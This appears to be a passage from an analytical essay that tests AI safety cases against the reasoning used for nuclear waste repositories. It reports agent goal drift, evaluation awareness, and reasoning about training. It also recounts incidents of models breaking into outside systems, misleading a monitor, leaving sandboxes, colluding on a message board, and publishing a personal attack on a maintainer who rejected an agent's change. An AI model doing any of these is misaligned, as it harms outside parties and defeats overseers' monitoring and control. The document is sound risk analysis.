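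To find out why the agents drifted, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Most of the drift disappeared, so the amount of text was probably not the main cause. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier replies with meaningless text, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests that agents partly copy the pattern of their past behavior. If so, a short run full of bad examples could cause more drift than a long one without them, and neither hours nor tokens would be the right measure of a run's length. But most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

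### Inheriting drift from another agent

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in the same simulation. When the goal was profit, all of them showed almost no drift over 30 quarters of pressure, with ten runs per model.

The newer models did worse when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 quarters and had its transcript in their context. Over the next ten quarters, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Models that reason before answering resisted drift better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. When the transcript also included a 32-quarter first phase with a different goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the assigned one. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money correctly, but kept the old stocks.

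The instructions may explain part of this. GPT-5-mini also fell short until the researchers stated explicitly that the budget included stocks the fund already held. The takeover test under pressure also relied on a single drifting transcript from GPT-4o mini, and another might have given different results.

Drift also depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while messages urged them to go by medical need. The newer models mostly kept to their instructions, though many people would prefer an agent that drifted here. When these models took over from a drifting agent, only Qwen3-235B still drifted notably. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue may be easier than managing a portfolio.

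### Memory and contact with other agents

An agent's memory can also affect whether it keeps to a plan. Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, built a game-playing agent in which ordinary code stored the plan outside the model. The agent never abandoned its plan with this store, but did so at essentially every step without it. The study is small, only two of the three runs without the store gave a usable score, and the agent never completed a level of any game. Still, it suggests that changing only the software around a model can completely change how much it drifts.

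Agents in a team can also drift by putting their own roles ahead of the shared goal. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a checking agent that keeps rejecting correct answers and sends its team into repeated revisions. They trained a supervising agent to step in in such cases, which raised a five-agent team's score by 5.34 points. An untrained supervisor made the team perform worse. These figures measure how much supervision helps with search tasks, but not how often teams drift.

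An agent can also pick up a harmful plan from other agents. METR's investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic later built a simplified simulation in which an agent could find notes from other agents explaining how to carry out a similar attack. None of the eight production models tested carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 trained to reward-hack did in 38 percent of runs. This suggests that training matters a great deal, but because the notes were written in advance, the test gives little evidence about how hundreds of agents would influence one another.

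### Thirty-four hours in the wrong setting

The longest runs in these studies came about by accident. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. The incidents involved seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work. The models were told to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of text. They were also told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

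In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. Throughout, its written reasoning mostly described the internet as a simulation.

The researchers stopped the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it had settled on the plan, the model acknowledged that they might in about 88 percent of its answers. By action 250 of about 1,880, the figure was around 15 percent, and it was near zero when the package went online. The evidence had not weakened. Separate copies of the model, shown each result from the run on its own, judged 79 percent of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly made that judgment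 about 1 percent of the time.

The researchers also replayed moments just before harmful actions and inserted a reminder to leave other systems alone. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped 90 percent of the time when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but only 40 percent when the reminder came three turns earlier.

In July, Anthropic said the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. By September, it thought it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. Stronger evidence that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to admit this but hardly changed its actions. Only an unambiguous statement stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, and in 22 percent of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead. The model's reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, which flagged about 1 percent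 of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning and about half when it could not.

The detailed measurements come from very few transcripts, and each replay began with a context that already contained the model's earlier actions. Anthropic had also given the models false information about where they were. But an accidental internet connection cannot explain every such incident, because Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions in a test where the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

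### When tools and tasks change

Another incident began because the environment changed partway through the task. An internal research model was attacking its assigned target machine when the machine shut down, as scheduled, after 24 hours. The model searched for the machine, reached the internet, concluded that the internet was a replica, and broke into neighboring systems. A test that ended before the shutdown would not have revealed this behavior, however many times Anthropic repeated it.

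The model eventually recognized a real company and stopped. When the researchers replayed the run from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. If every further ten actions gave it the same independent chance of stopping, the probability that it would still be going after 500 actions would be

0.945^50 ≈ 0.06

But if its decisions are strongly correlated, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

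Having a way to quit made a large difference. When the researchers told the model that it could end a broken task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of finding its target gone. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to quit when it lost its target, but the command did not work. It tried to quit seven more times during the run, and broke into an outside system in the meantime.

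Developers also want agents that do not give up easily, which can make this problem worse. OpenAI reports that its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the restricted environment they run in. A newer model built for long tasks often kept trying, sometimes by looking for ways to act outside the sandbox.

People can also change an agent's situation. Anthropic (2026) describes an autonomous agent that submitted a change to a software project. When the volunteer in charge rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reconsider. The same post mentions an agent that runs an office shop, so some agents already work in open-ended roles. The attack shows that an agent in such a role can behave badly, but one incident isn't enough to estimate how often this happens.

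### Recognizing a test

Many of the figures above come from simulations, so evaluation awareness could distort them. Researchers look for it by checking whether a model's reasoning mentions a test, asking the model directly, or comparing its behavior in more and less realistic settings.

The company Neo Research gave several models fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation. According to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, Kimi K2.6 scored 60 percent for recognizing the test and adjusting its response, GLM 5.1 scored 39 percent, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17 percent. The researchers attributed DeepSeek's low score to weaker reasoning, which would mean better models are harder to test. These rates apply to one kind of scenario, and would probably be lower in a more realistic one.

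Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of tasks that it takes to be real, but in only 1 percent of tests that it recognizes. If it recognizes 60 percent of its tests, the developer will observe a rate of

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 10% = 4.6%

which is less than half the rate in ordinary use.

The developer could look only at tests that the model did not recognize as tests, but it is often hard to tell which those are. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, found that OpenAI's o3 and newer models reasoned more about their own situation over the course of reinforcement learning aimed at improving capabilities. By the end of that training, OpenAI found some of this reasoning so elaborate that researchers struggled to say whether the model thought it was in a test. According to a forum post by Ivanov, Apollo said it could not properly assess Claude Opus 4.6's alignment, partly because of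 the model's awareness of being evaluated.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous. A model may recognize a safety test but wrongly conclude that the tester wants it to follow dangerous instructions. When Anthropic recreated the security exercises as simulations, the models took severely harmful actions only when they expressed a correct belief that the setting was at least partly fake. The resulting rates may overstate the danger in ordinary use. But Mythos 5 also called the internet fake when it was real. To correct a test result for awareness, a developer would need to know whether awareness makes that model look safer or more dangerous in that test.

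### Replacing the model

A new model can behave quite differently from the one it replaces. The table shows two results from Anthropic's simulations. The first column of figures covers the recreated security exercises, and the second covers coding tasks that a model could not finish without probing or leaving its sandbox.

| Claude model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
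|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Nobody could have predicted the 82 percent for Mythos 5 from the results of the four models above it, and Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal the problem. The latest models attempt to leave the sandbox less often. The absolute rates are uncertain because the software running the simulations is designed to provoke bad behavior.

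Changes during training are hard to interpret as well. Anthropic scored models from 1 to 10 for biased reasoning, which means explaining away evidence or rules that stand in the way of a task. Opus 5's average improved from about 4.4 early in reinforcement learning to about 1.7 late in the process. Yet the share of its training episodes with milder forms of biased reasoning stayed between 2.5 and 2.7 percent, so a developer who watched only the training episodes would have missed the improvement.

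Models can also reason about how training will change them. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found this while reviewing ordinary tests of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The model occasionally considered that training might make actions like its own more likely in future models, and took this into account when deciding how to act. Nobody had prompted it to do this, and the tests did not mention training. OpenAI has reported similar reasoning in an internal model, which sometimes asked for its outputs to be left out of training.

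This matters because a misaligned model could behave well during training to keep its goals, then pursue them after release. GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted, so the finding is evidence that it can do this, not that it has a hidden harmful goal. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of reasoning about how to earn rewards. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai made the model by scaling up the fine-tuning recipe of its predecessor, GLM-5.2. Researchers would need to measure how often the habit appears at several stages of training to find out whether the extra fine-tuning made it more common, and Højmark and Newman call for such studies.

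Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* gives some reason to expect continuity between models. It argues that the behavior developers aim for now will strongly influence later models, even though OpenAI's written specification covers at most the next three months. But the Claude models in the table differ greatly, despite their developer's similar aims.

### Rates without a law

Researchers have measured rates of drift in simulated runs, of test recognition in some models, and of harmful actions in successive Claude models. Each rate is specific to the model and setting. Evidence about large groups of agents, changes of users and tools in real work, and reasoning about future training consists mainly of examples. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found only the four incidents. These figures don't give a useful rate, because the search covered many kinds of work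 and few of the transcripts would have combined an impossible security exercise with an open internet connection.

The closest thing to a law of how AI behavior changes applies to training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several training setups. The framework could help explain why two models turned out differently. But to forecast a future model's behavior, a developer would also have to know the pressures in training that has not happened yet. The framework does not cover drift within a single run of a trained model, when the weights stay fixed.

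Mythos 5 stopped in 90 percent of replays when a reminder came last, and in 55, 45 and 40 percent when one, two and three turns followed the reminder. If the effect fell by the same proportion each turn, as radioactivity does over equal periods, the first two figures would imply about 34 percent after two turns and 21 percent after three, both below the measured rates. The effect might level off near 40 percent, or it might keep falling by five points a turn and disappear eleven turns after the reminder. Both possibilities fit the last measurements, and there is no known law of model behavior for predicting which would hold over a run of a thousand turns.

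## Applying repository reasoning to AI systems

Developers have no law of model behavior that would let them calculate the effects of months of AI use the way SKB calculated corrosion. But repository arguments also rely on other conditions: change is slow, the hazard declines, the system is passive, the surroundings do not respond to the argument, the barriers would fail for separate reasons, and the analogues share a mechanism with the repository. An AI system that met most of these conditions might still support a long safety claim.

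Published comparisons between nuclear technology and AI mostly concern topics other than waste disposal. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorted them into four areas: the early development of a new technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety regulation. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) come closer in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, arguing that traditional safety cases depend on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known failure modes, which modern AI systems lack. No published work seems to test AI against each condition of a repository argument, so the judgments that follow are new, and no specialist has reviewed them.

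The answers depend on the AI system. At one extreme is a small, offline image model with fixed weights that classifies photographs of welds as sound or flawed. At the other are agents with passwords and internet access that maintain a company's software for days at a time.

### Laws of behavior

In one respect, AI developers know the governing laws better than geologists do, because a model's output comes from arithmetic on its weights and its input. Anyone who has both, along with the same random numbers, can in principle repeat the calculation exactly. For the weld inspector, engineers might prove that a slight change in a given photograph's brightness never alters the verdict. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) argues that the most dependable quantitative assurances about advanced AI will have to be provable.

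Knowing an AI system's arithmetic, however, is like knowing the physics of every copper atom. SKB needed a simpler rule that links the supply of sulfide to the loss of copper. Nobody has a comparable rule that links an agent's instructions and surroundings to what it will do on its twentieth day. Feakins and colleagues expect formal proof to be difficult for general-purpose neural networks, since engineers have long doubted that it is practical even for simpler software. Jones and colleagues fitted a straight line to near misses, and it describes a real regularity, but it has been checked only over a limited range.

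The best AI counterpart to SKB's sulfide limit is a limit on what an agent can reach. An agent with a prepaid card holding $500 cannot spend more than $500 on that card, whatever it is trying to do. This bound doesn't depend on a theory of the agent's behavior, so developers can know the rules that govern the limits around an agent much better than those that govern the agent itself. The bound stops being useful if the agent gets hold of another card, much as Claude Mythos 5 got hold of a leaked password.

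### Slow change and a declining hazard

Copper starts to corrode after burial, but a model's fixed weights do not wear out. If the file stays intact, the weld-inspection model will classify the same photographs the same way in ten years. Changes would have to come from outside the model, such as a new camera or welding method, and the factory can control those.

A company that runs software agents has less control. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI products depend on models that another firm maintains and may update without notice. Criminals and defenders also change their methods from month to month. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) doubted in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that a model of one typical attack could cover the risks of one year, let alone several.

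Software can also do damage faster than people can respond. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe a 2012 failure at the trading firm Knight Capital. Within 45 minutes, faulty code sent more than four million orders to the market, and the firm lost over $460 million. An AI agent with the same access could act just as fast.

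AI systems have no equivalent of a half-life. The closest thing is that software companies fix the weaknesses an old model can exploit. A developer can also delete a model, an option repository operators don't have with plutonium. If no copies exist, deletion ends the danger of further actions by the model. But a model with fixed weights can become more dangerous if its users give it more money, better tools or access to more important systems.

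The total hazard also grows with use. If the number of runs doubles every quarter, the last quarter accounts for

8 ÷ (1 + 2 + 4 + 8) ≈ 53 percent

of the year's runs. More than half of the exposure then comes when the tests from before January are at their oldest. With nuclear waste, as the Nuclear Energy Agency notes, uncertainty grows with time while the hazard falls, so forecasts are weakest when less depends on them. With AI agents, uncertainty and hazard can grow together.

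### Passive barriers and indifferent surroundings

A repository has to keep working without power or staff, but an AI model cannot act without power, so loss of upkeep alone may make it safer. The weld inspector is also passive in that it only returns a verdict.

Agents are harder to contain than nuclear waste because they look for ways around obstacles. An agent that meets a blocked connection may look for a password, whereas groundwater follows the fractures in the rock. Agents' safeguards, such as monitors and human reviewers, also need constant upkeep. If a monitor breaks and the agents keep working, the company may lose its protection without noticing. Developers can reduce this weakness by making the agents stop whenever the monitor stops, as a train's brakes come on when air pressure fails.

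Publishing a general-purpose model's safety case could weaken it, because attackers can read it and later models may learn from text that describes the tests. What SKB publishes about copper does not change how the copper behaves. Publishing the weld inspector's mistakes would be nearly as harmless, although a dishonest supplier might learn which flaws the camera misses.

An AI developer's own work can also undermine its safety argument. Barrett and colleagues point out that situational awareness, a model's understanding of itself and its surroundings, makes an AI product more useful. A developer that argues its model is safe because it lacks this ability will probably also be trying to add it, whereas SKB had no commercial reason to make its groundwater more corrosive.

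General-purpose AI therefore fails this condition fairly clearly. Secret tests would reduce these effects, but they would weaken another part of the safety argument by making outside review harder. OpenAI says the most informative evidence about advanced models often relies on private conversations that only the developer can use.

### Separate causes of failure

A company can place several barriers around an agent that work in different ways. Training may make the agent less likely to attempt something harmful, and a spending cap at the bank still works if the training fails. A backup on a disconnected disk can survive the failure of both. Since different organizations build these safeguards in different ways, a single mistake is unlikely to defeat them all.

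A shared cause of failure is also easy to introduce. The monitor may be a copy of the model it watches, or the agents may have written the code that restricts them. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a weakness in one copy is present in all of them. Barrett and colleagues list this correlation among the reasons oversight that works for employees may not work for AI. They also describe how a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024.

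Jackson and colleagues found that most current models of AI risk assume their inputs are independent, although developers can rarely justify this assumption. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection, so one improvement in capability could weaken several barriers at once. Checking for such links takes a lot of work because even ten inputs form 45 pairs.

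Even so, this is one of the conditions developers can influence most. They can choose a monitor from another company, deny agents access to the code that restricts them, and store backups where no agent can reach them, although they cannot choose the laws that govern a model's behavior.

### Analogues for AI behavior

The test for old copper and uranium ore also works for the comparisons people make with AI.

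| Analogue | Same mechanism | Known history | Comparable conditions | Fair sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier models | Largely, if their training was similar | Good where developers kept records | Often fewer tools and shorter tasks | Mostly released models, and only misbehavior that somebody noticed |
| Deliberately misaligned models | Uncertain, because researchers created the misalignment | Very good | Laboratory tasks | Only kinds that researchers thought of |
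| Human institutions | Partly for controls, but not for motives | Long, with many recorded failures | Slower, with more varied members | Uneven, because some failures stay secret |
| Biological evolution | Only in outline | Long, but scientists have to reconstruct much of it | Very different | Poor for human-level intelligence, with one surviving human species |

Earlier models are the best of these analogues, and developers can use them to make predictions and later check those predictions against evidence. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams et al., 2026) describes one method. OpenAI takes recent conversations with an older model, removes that model's reply and has the new model write its own. The requests are ordinary, so the new model has few clues that anyone is testing it. Researchers count each kind of misbehavior in the new replies, then do the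 same for real conversations after release.

OpenAI applied the method to four models in its GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before they saw any data from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that when the rate of a misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they correctly predicted the direction of the change 92 percent of the time. This test was stronger than the one at Peña Blanca, where modelers had already calibrated their model with data from the site.

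However, getting the direction right is much easier than estimating a one-in-a-million rate. Each replay also starts from a conversation that the older model helped shape. In a run lasting several days, the new model might have made different choices early on and reached situations that do not appear in the old records.

Deliberately misaligned models are most useful for testing safeguards. If a monitor misses an attempt that researchers planted, the developer knows the monitor has a gap. Even if it catches every planted attempt, the developer still needs reason to think that real ones would look similar. These models provide almost no evidence about how often misalignment arises by accident, just as drilling a hole in a canister provides no evidence about how often canisters corrode.

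Human institutions have a long record of controlling people who might do harm. Google DeepMind used this record in its inability case to argue that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues respond with the examples of Knight Capital and CrowdStrike, where a single faulty change did enormous damage and nobody needed special skill at hiding. Some controls also may not carry over to AI. A bank asks two employees to approve a large payment because they are unlikely to make the same mistake or plan the same theft, but two copies of one model provide much less protection.

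Some people use evolution to argue that AI training can produce unintended aims. Natural selection favored people who had children, yet people invented contraception. This shows that selecting for one result can produce minds that pursue another. But developers, unlike evolution, can choose the training data, examine the model and start again. The analogy supports the possibility of misalignment, though it can't be used to estimate how often misalignment would occur.

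The spread of antibiotic resistance is a narrower and better biological comparison. An antibiotic kills the bacteria it works on and leaves the resistant ones to multiply. Similarly, if a developer penalizes only the misbehavior that a monitor catches, training may favor forms that the monitor misses. Researchers have watched resistance develop many times, so it is well documented. The mechanism is similar enough to justify looking for the same effect in training, but a developer cannot use data on bacteria to estimate how large that effect will be.

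### Claims that expire and renew

A defender of AI safety cases can reply that most of these conditions matter only for claims that cover long periods. SKB has to argue about the year 50,000 now because nobody may be there to fix the repository then. An AI developer can make a claim that covers three months, watch what happens, and renew the claim or withdraw the model. This is a good reply because renewing short claims replaces a forecast about distant conditions with a series of shorter forecasts that people can check.

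It also requires a safety case that is updated throughout the system's life. Feakins and colleagues say safety engineers maintain a safety case from the start of development until the system goes out of service, whereas much of the AI literature concentrates on the decision to release a model. They note that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not simply because the test aircraft did not crash. Lee and colleagues propose software that would link each claim to current measurements and update the case as the system changes. In such a dynamic safety case, a claim that a monitor catches 90 percent of planted attempts would no longer hold if the measured figure fell to 80 percent.

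The safety case also needs the validity limits that Barrett and colleagues called for in their review. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists a statement of scope as one of the four parts of a safety case.

Short claims do not make the total risk small, though. Suppose each three-month claim allows a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe. Over ten years, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 33 percent

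if the risk stays the same and the periods are independent. A regulator would therefore need a limit on the cumulative risk as well as on each claim.

Withdrawal also helps only if somebody notices the problem while it can still be fixed. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) notes that American nuclear regulators updated their rules after accidents such as Three Mile Island and Fukushima. Many warnings about AI, however, concern a loss of control that would leave no second chance. The same work presents the counterargument that most AI failures so far have been gradual and visible. That is a good reason to learn from them, but it does not show that the first very serious failure will be gradual too. Less dramatic harm can also be irreversible, as when an agent publishes medical records or hides a weakness in code that thousands of companies install.

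A developer can switch off its own service within minutes, but it cannot withdraw a model that other people have downloaded, and those copies may keep running for as long as anyone wants to use them. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) points out that nuclear fission needs rare materials and complex facilities, whereas AI models spread easily once their weights are public. Releasing the weights is therefore more like closing a repository than starting a trial, and a safety claim that covers only three months cannot justify it. Theft can have the same result, so even a short-term claim depends on the security of the weights.

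Review also takes time. Barrett and colleagues' team of six worked about one day a week for three months, or about four person-months, to complete one round. A claim that held for only three months would have expired by the time they finished. The same people might have needed only about three weeks working full-time, so more money and staff can speed up review. They can't shorten a test of whether agents still behave well after two months of continuous work, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time that test ends.

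### A one-year claim for a million runs

To see what a limited claim would require, consider a hypothetical company whose agents maintain software for its customers. The company expects them to make a million runs in a year. It might claim:

> For one year from January 1, this version of the model, with the listed tools and safeguards, will average at most one severe action per million runs of the listed kinds of work.

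The company defines a severe action as one that breaks into an outside system, exposes private records, permanently destroys a customer's data or causes a loss of more than $1 million. It also names the person who accepts the remaining risk, a step Feakins and colleagues describe as normal practice in safety engineering. That person should not also be responsible for selling the service.

If severe actions occur independently at an average of exactly one a year, there is about a 26 percent chance of two or more in the year. To be 95 percent confident of seeing no more than one, the company would need an average of about 0.36. The rest of the example uses the looser requirement of one on average.

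Before launch, the company runs 30,000 different tasks in a realistic simulation with its outer safeguards switched off. It counts every attempted severe action as a failure and finds none. By the rule of three, the rate of attempts is below 1 in 10,000, which still allows up to 100 severe actions in a million runs. Other arguments must justify the remaining 100-fold reduction in risk. Justifying it by testing alone would take three million runs without a failure, three times as many as the agents will do in the whole year.

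Even the starting figure depends on the tests differing from one another and the model not recognizing them. If the company ran 3,000 tasks ten times each, the missing factor would be closer to 1,000.

### Finding a factor of 100

The company can try to show that attempts are rarer than its tests could establish. One method, importance sampling, uses an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often. Suppose the altered model takes a certain severe action in one run out of 50, and the original is 20,000 times less likely to follow the same steps. The estimated rate for the original is then

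1/50 ÷ 20,000 = 1 in a million

although nobody has run it a million times. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applied this method to harmful answers and estimated probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. But the altered model may almost never take a route that the original occasionally takes. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that such gaps can make the estimate unstable or useless.

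Another method breaks a rare event into more common steps. If each of six increasingly serious steps has a one-in-ten chance of following the one before, the last has a probability of one in a million. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers, in some cases with only 200 evaluations. Those behaviors are easy to score by severity, but a break-in may not be. The researchers also caution that their probabilities apply to the prompts they generated, not to ordinary use.

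Both methods are better at revealing an unexpectedly high rate than at proving a low one. A high estimate gives the company a reason to delay the launch, but a low one could mean that the method missed something. Both methods are also reliable only if next year's work resembles the tests. Jones and colleagues note that a trial with early users can partly correct for a mismatch, but not for changes over time.

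A record of real use could supply more of the factor. OpenAI monitored tens of millions of coding runs by its internal agents over five months and found none that reached its highest level of severity, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. If the number was 30 million, the rule of three would give a bound of 1 in 10 million, which is ten times better than the hypothetical company needs. But the record covers only one kind of work, done for OpenAI's own staff, and only misbehavior that the monitor could recognize. Claude's break-ins happened during security exercises, and a clean record of ordinary coding would have been little evidence of how it would behave in them. A new fleet also starts with no record of its own. After 300,000 clean runs, its bound would be 1 in 100,000, which still allows seven severe actions in the remaining 700,000 runs.

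The company must also avoid counting the same evidence twice. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a training method reduced the rate of scheming from more than 10 percent to less than 1 percent. If the company used such a method before its 30,000 tests, the test result already includes the benefit, so the company cannot also divide the rate by ten.

Safeguards outside the model are a more promising source, because the company switched them off for the tests. The table shows one set of safeguards that would supply the whole factor if they failed independently.

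| Safeguard | Factor | Evidence that would count | What could reduce the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine out of ten runs have no access to anything that would allow a severe action | 10 | Agents repeatedly try and fail to gain more access | Risky behavior is concentrated in the runs that do have access |
| A monitor from another developer blocks four out of five remaining attempts | 5 | It stops varied attempts planted by people who did not build it | The agent's written reasoning misleads the monitor |
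| People stop half of the attempts that get past the monitor | 2 | Reviewers catch planted attempts during a normal working day | Reviewers see only the agent's own summary, or have too much to read |

Together, these safeguards would let through

0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1 percent

of attempts, or one severe action a year. But suppose that in 3 percent of attempts the agent finds an administrator's password, which lets it avoid all three safeguards. The share that gets through is then

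0.03 + 0.97 × 0.01 ≈ 4 percent

and the company should allow for about four severe actions a year. The factor has shrunk from 100 to about 25. If the company reduces the share of attempts that use the password to 0.5 percent, the safeguards must still supply a factor of about 200 against the other attempts.

Planting more attempts would not necessarily reveal this problem. If the company planted 300 attempts and none got through, the rule of three would put an upper bound of 1 percent on the failure rate, which would appear to supply the whole factor. This test is cheap, but if none of the attempts used an administrator's password, it would not test the most important route. The company would learn more by paying an outside team to look for a single action that defeats several safeguards.

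The calculation may also omit some risks. Jackson and colleagues observe that models covering only selected scenarios tend to give a lower bound on the total risk, while a safety claim needs an upper bound. The nuclear industry deals with this partly by using two kinds of analysis. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) explains that plant operators calculate the probabilities of many accidents, but must also show that the plant can withstand a limited set of failures, however unlikely.

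The company could do the same by assuming that an agent tries to delete everything it can reach on its first day. If agents can't reach the backups and staff have practiced restoring them, the deletion would be expensive but not permanent, so it would count as severe only if it cost more than $1 million. This argument deserves more weight than a low estimated rate of misbehavior because it doesn't depend on how often agents misbehave. It doesn't help with stolen records, because restoring a backup can't make them private again.

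A reviewer could reasonably accept a factor of 100 if most of it came from restricted access and recoverable damage. A case that relied mainly on low estimates of the model's tendency to misbehave would be much weaker. All these factors also need to be reliable, because multiplying the first figure, a 95 percent upper bound, by a best guess about a monitor does not produce another 95 percent bound.

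### When the claim should end early

The company should decide before launch which events would make it withdraw the claim, when it has less to lose by being strict. A severe action is the obvious one, but its timing matters. If the true rate is one in a million runs, the chance of a severe action in the first 10,000 runs is about 1 percent, so an early one would be strong evidence that the claim was wrong. One near the end of the year would be less surprising, but the company should still pause the fleet until it knows the cause, because every copy may have the same weakness.

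Other events should end the claim even if no customer has suffered any harm:

- The model, its instructions, its tools or its memory changes in a way that the tests did not cover.
- The agents start working for longer than the longest test, or on kinds of work outside the list.
- Reviewers find that the model recognized many of the 30,000 tests.
- A safeguard performs worse in regular drills than the claim assumes.
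- Someone finds a single route around several safeguards.
- Another company's agents, running the same model, take a severe action that these agents could also take.
- The fleet reaches a million runs before the end of the year.

If somebody steals the weights, the claim can still hold for the company's own agents only if the theft does not help attackers manipulate them. The claim never covered the stolen copies, so the company would need a separate plan for those.

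These rules work only if people look for problems. A hidden weakness in a customer's software might go unnoticed until long after the year ends, so the claim would appear to have held. The company could ask outside experts to review a random sample of finished work. Even 3,000 clean reviews would only bound the rate at 1 in 1,000, which is not enough to confirm the claim. But the reviews could still reveal a kind of damage that the monitor never flags.

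The company must also be able to stop running the agents. If its customers have dismissed everyone who could maintain the software without them, a shutdown might itself cause serious harm, and managers would have a strong reason to explain away the warning. An expiry date is therefore credible only if the company has tested how its customers would manage without the agents.
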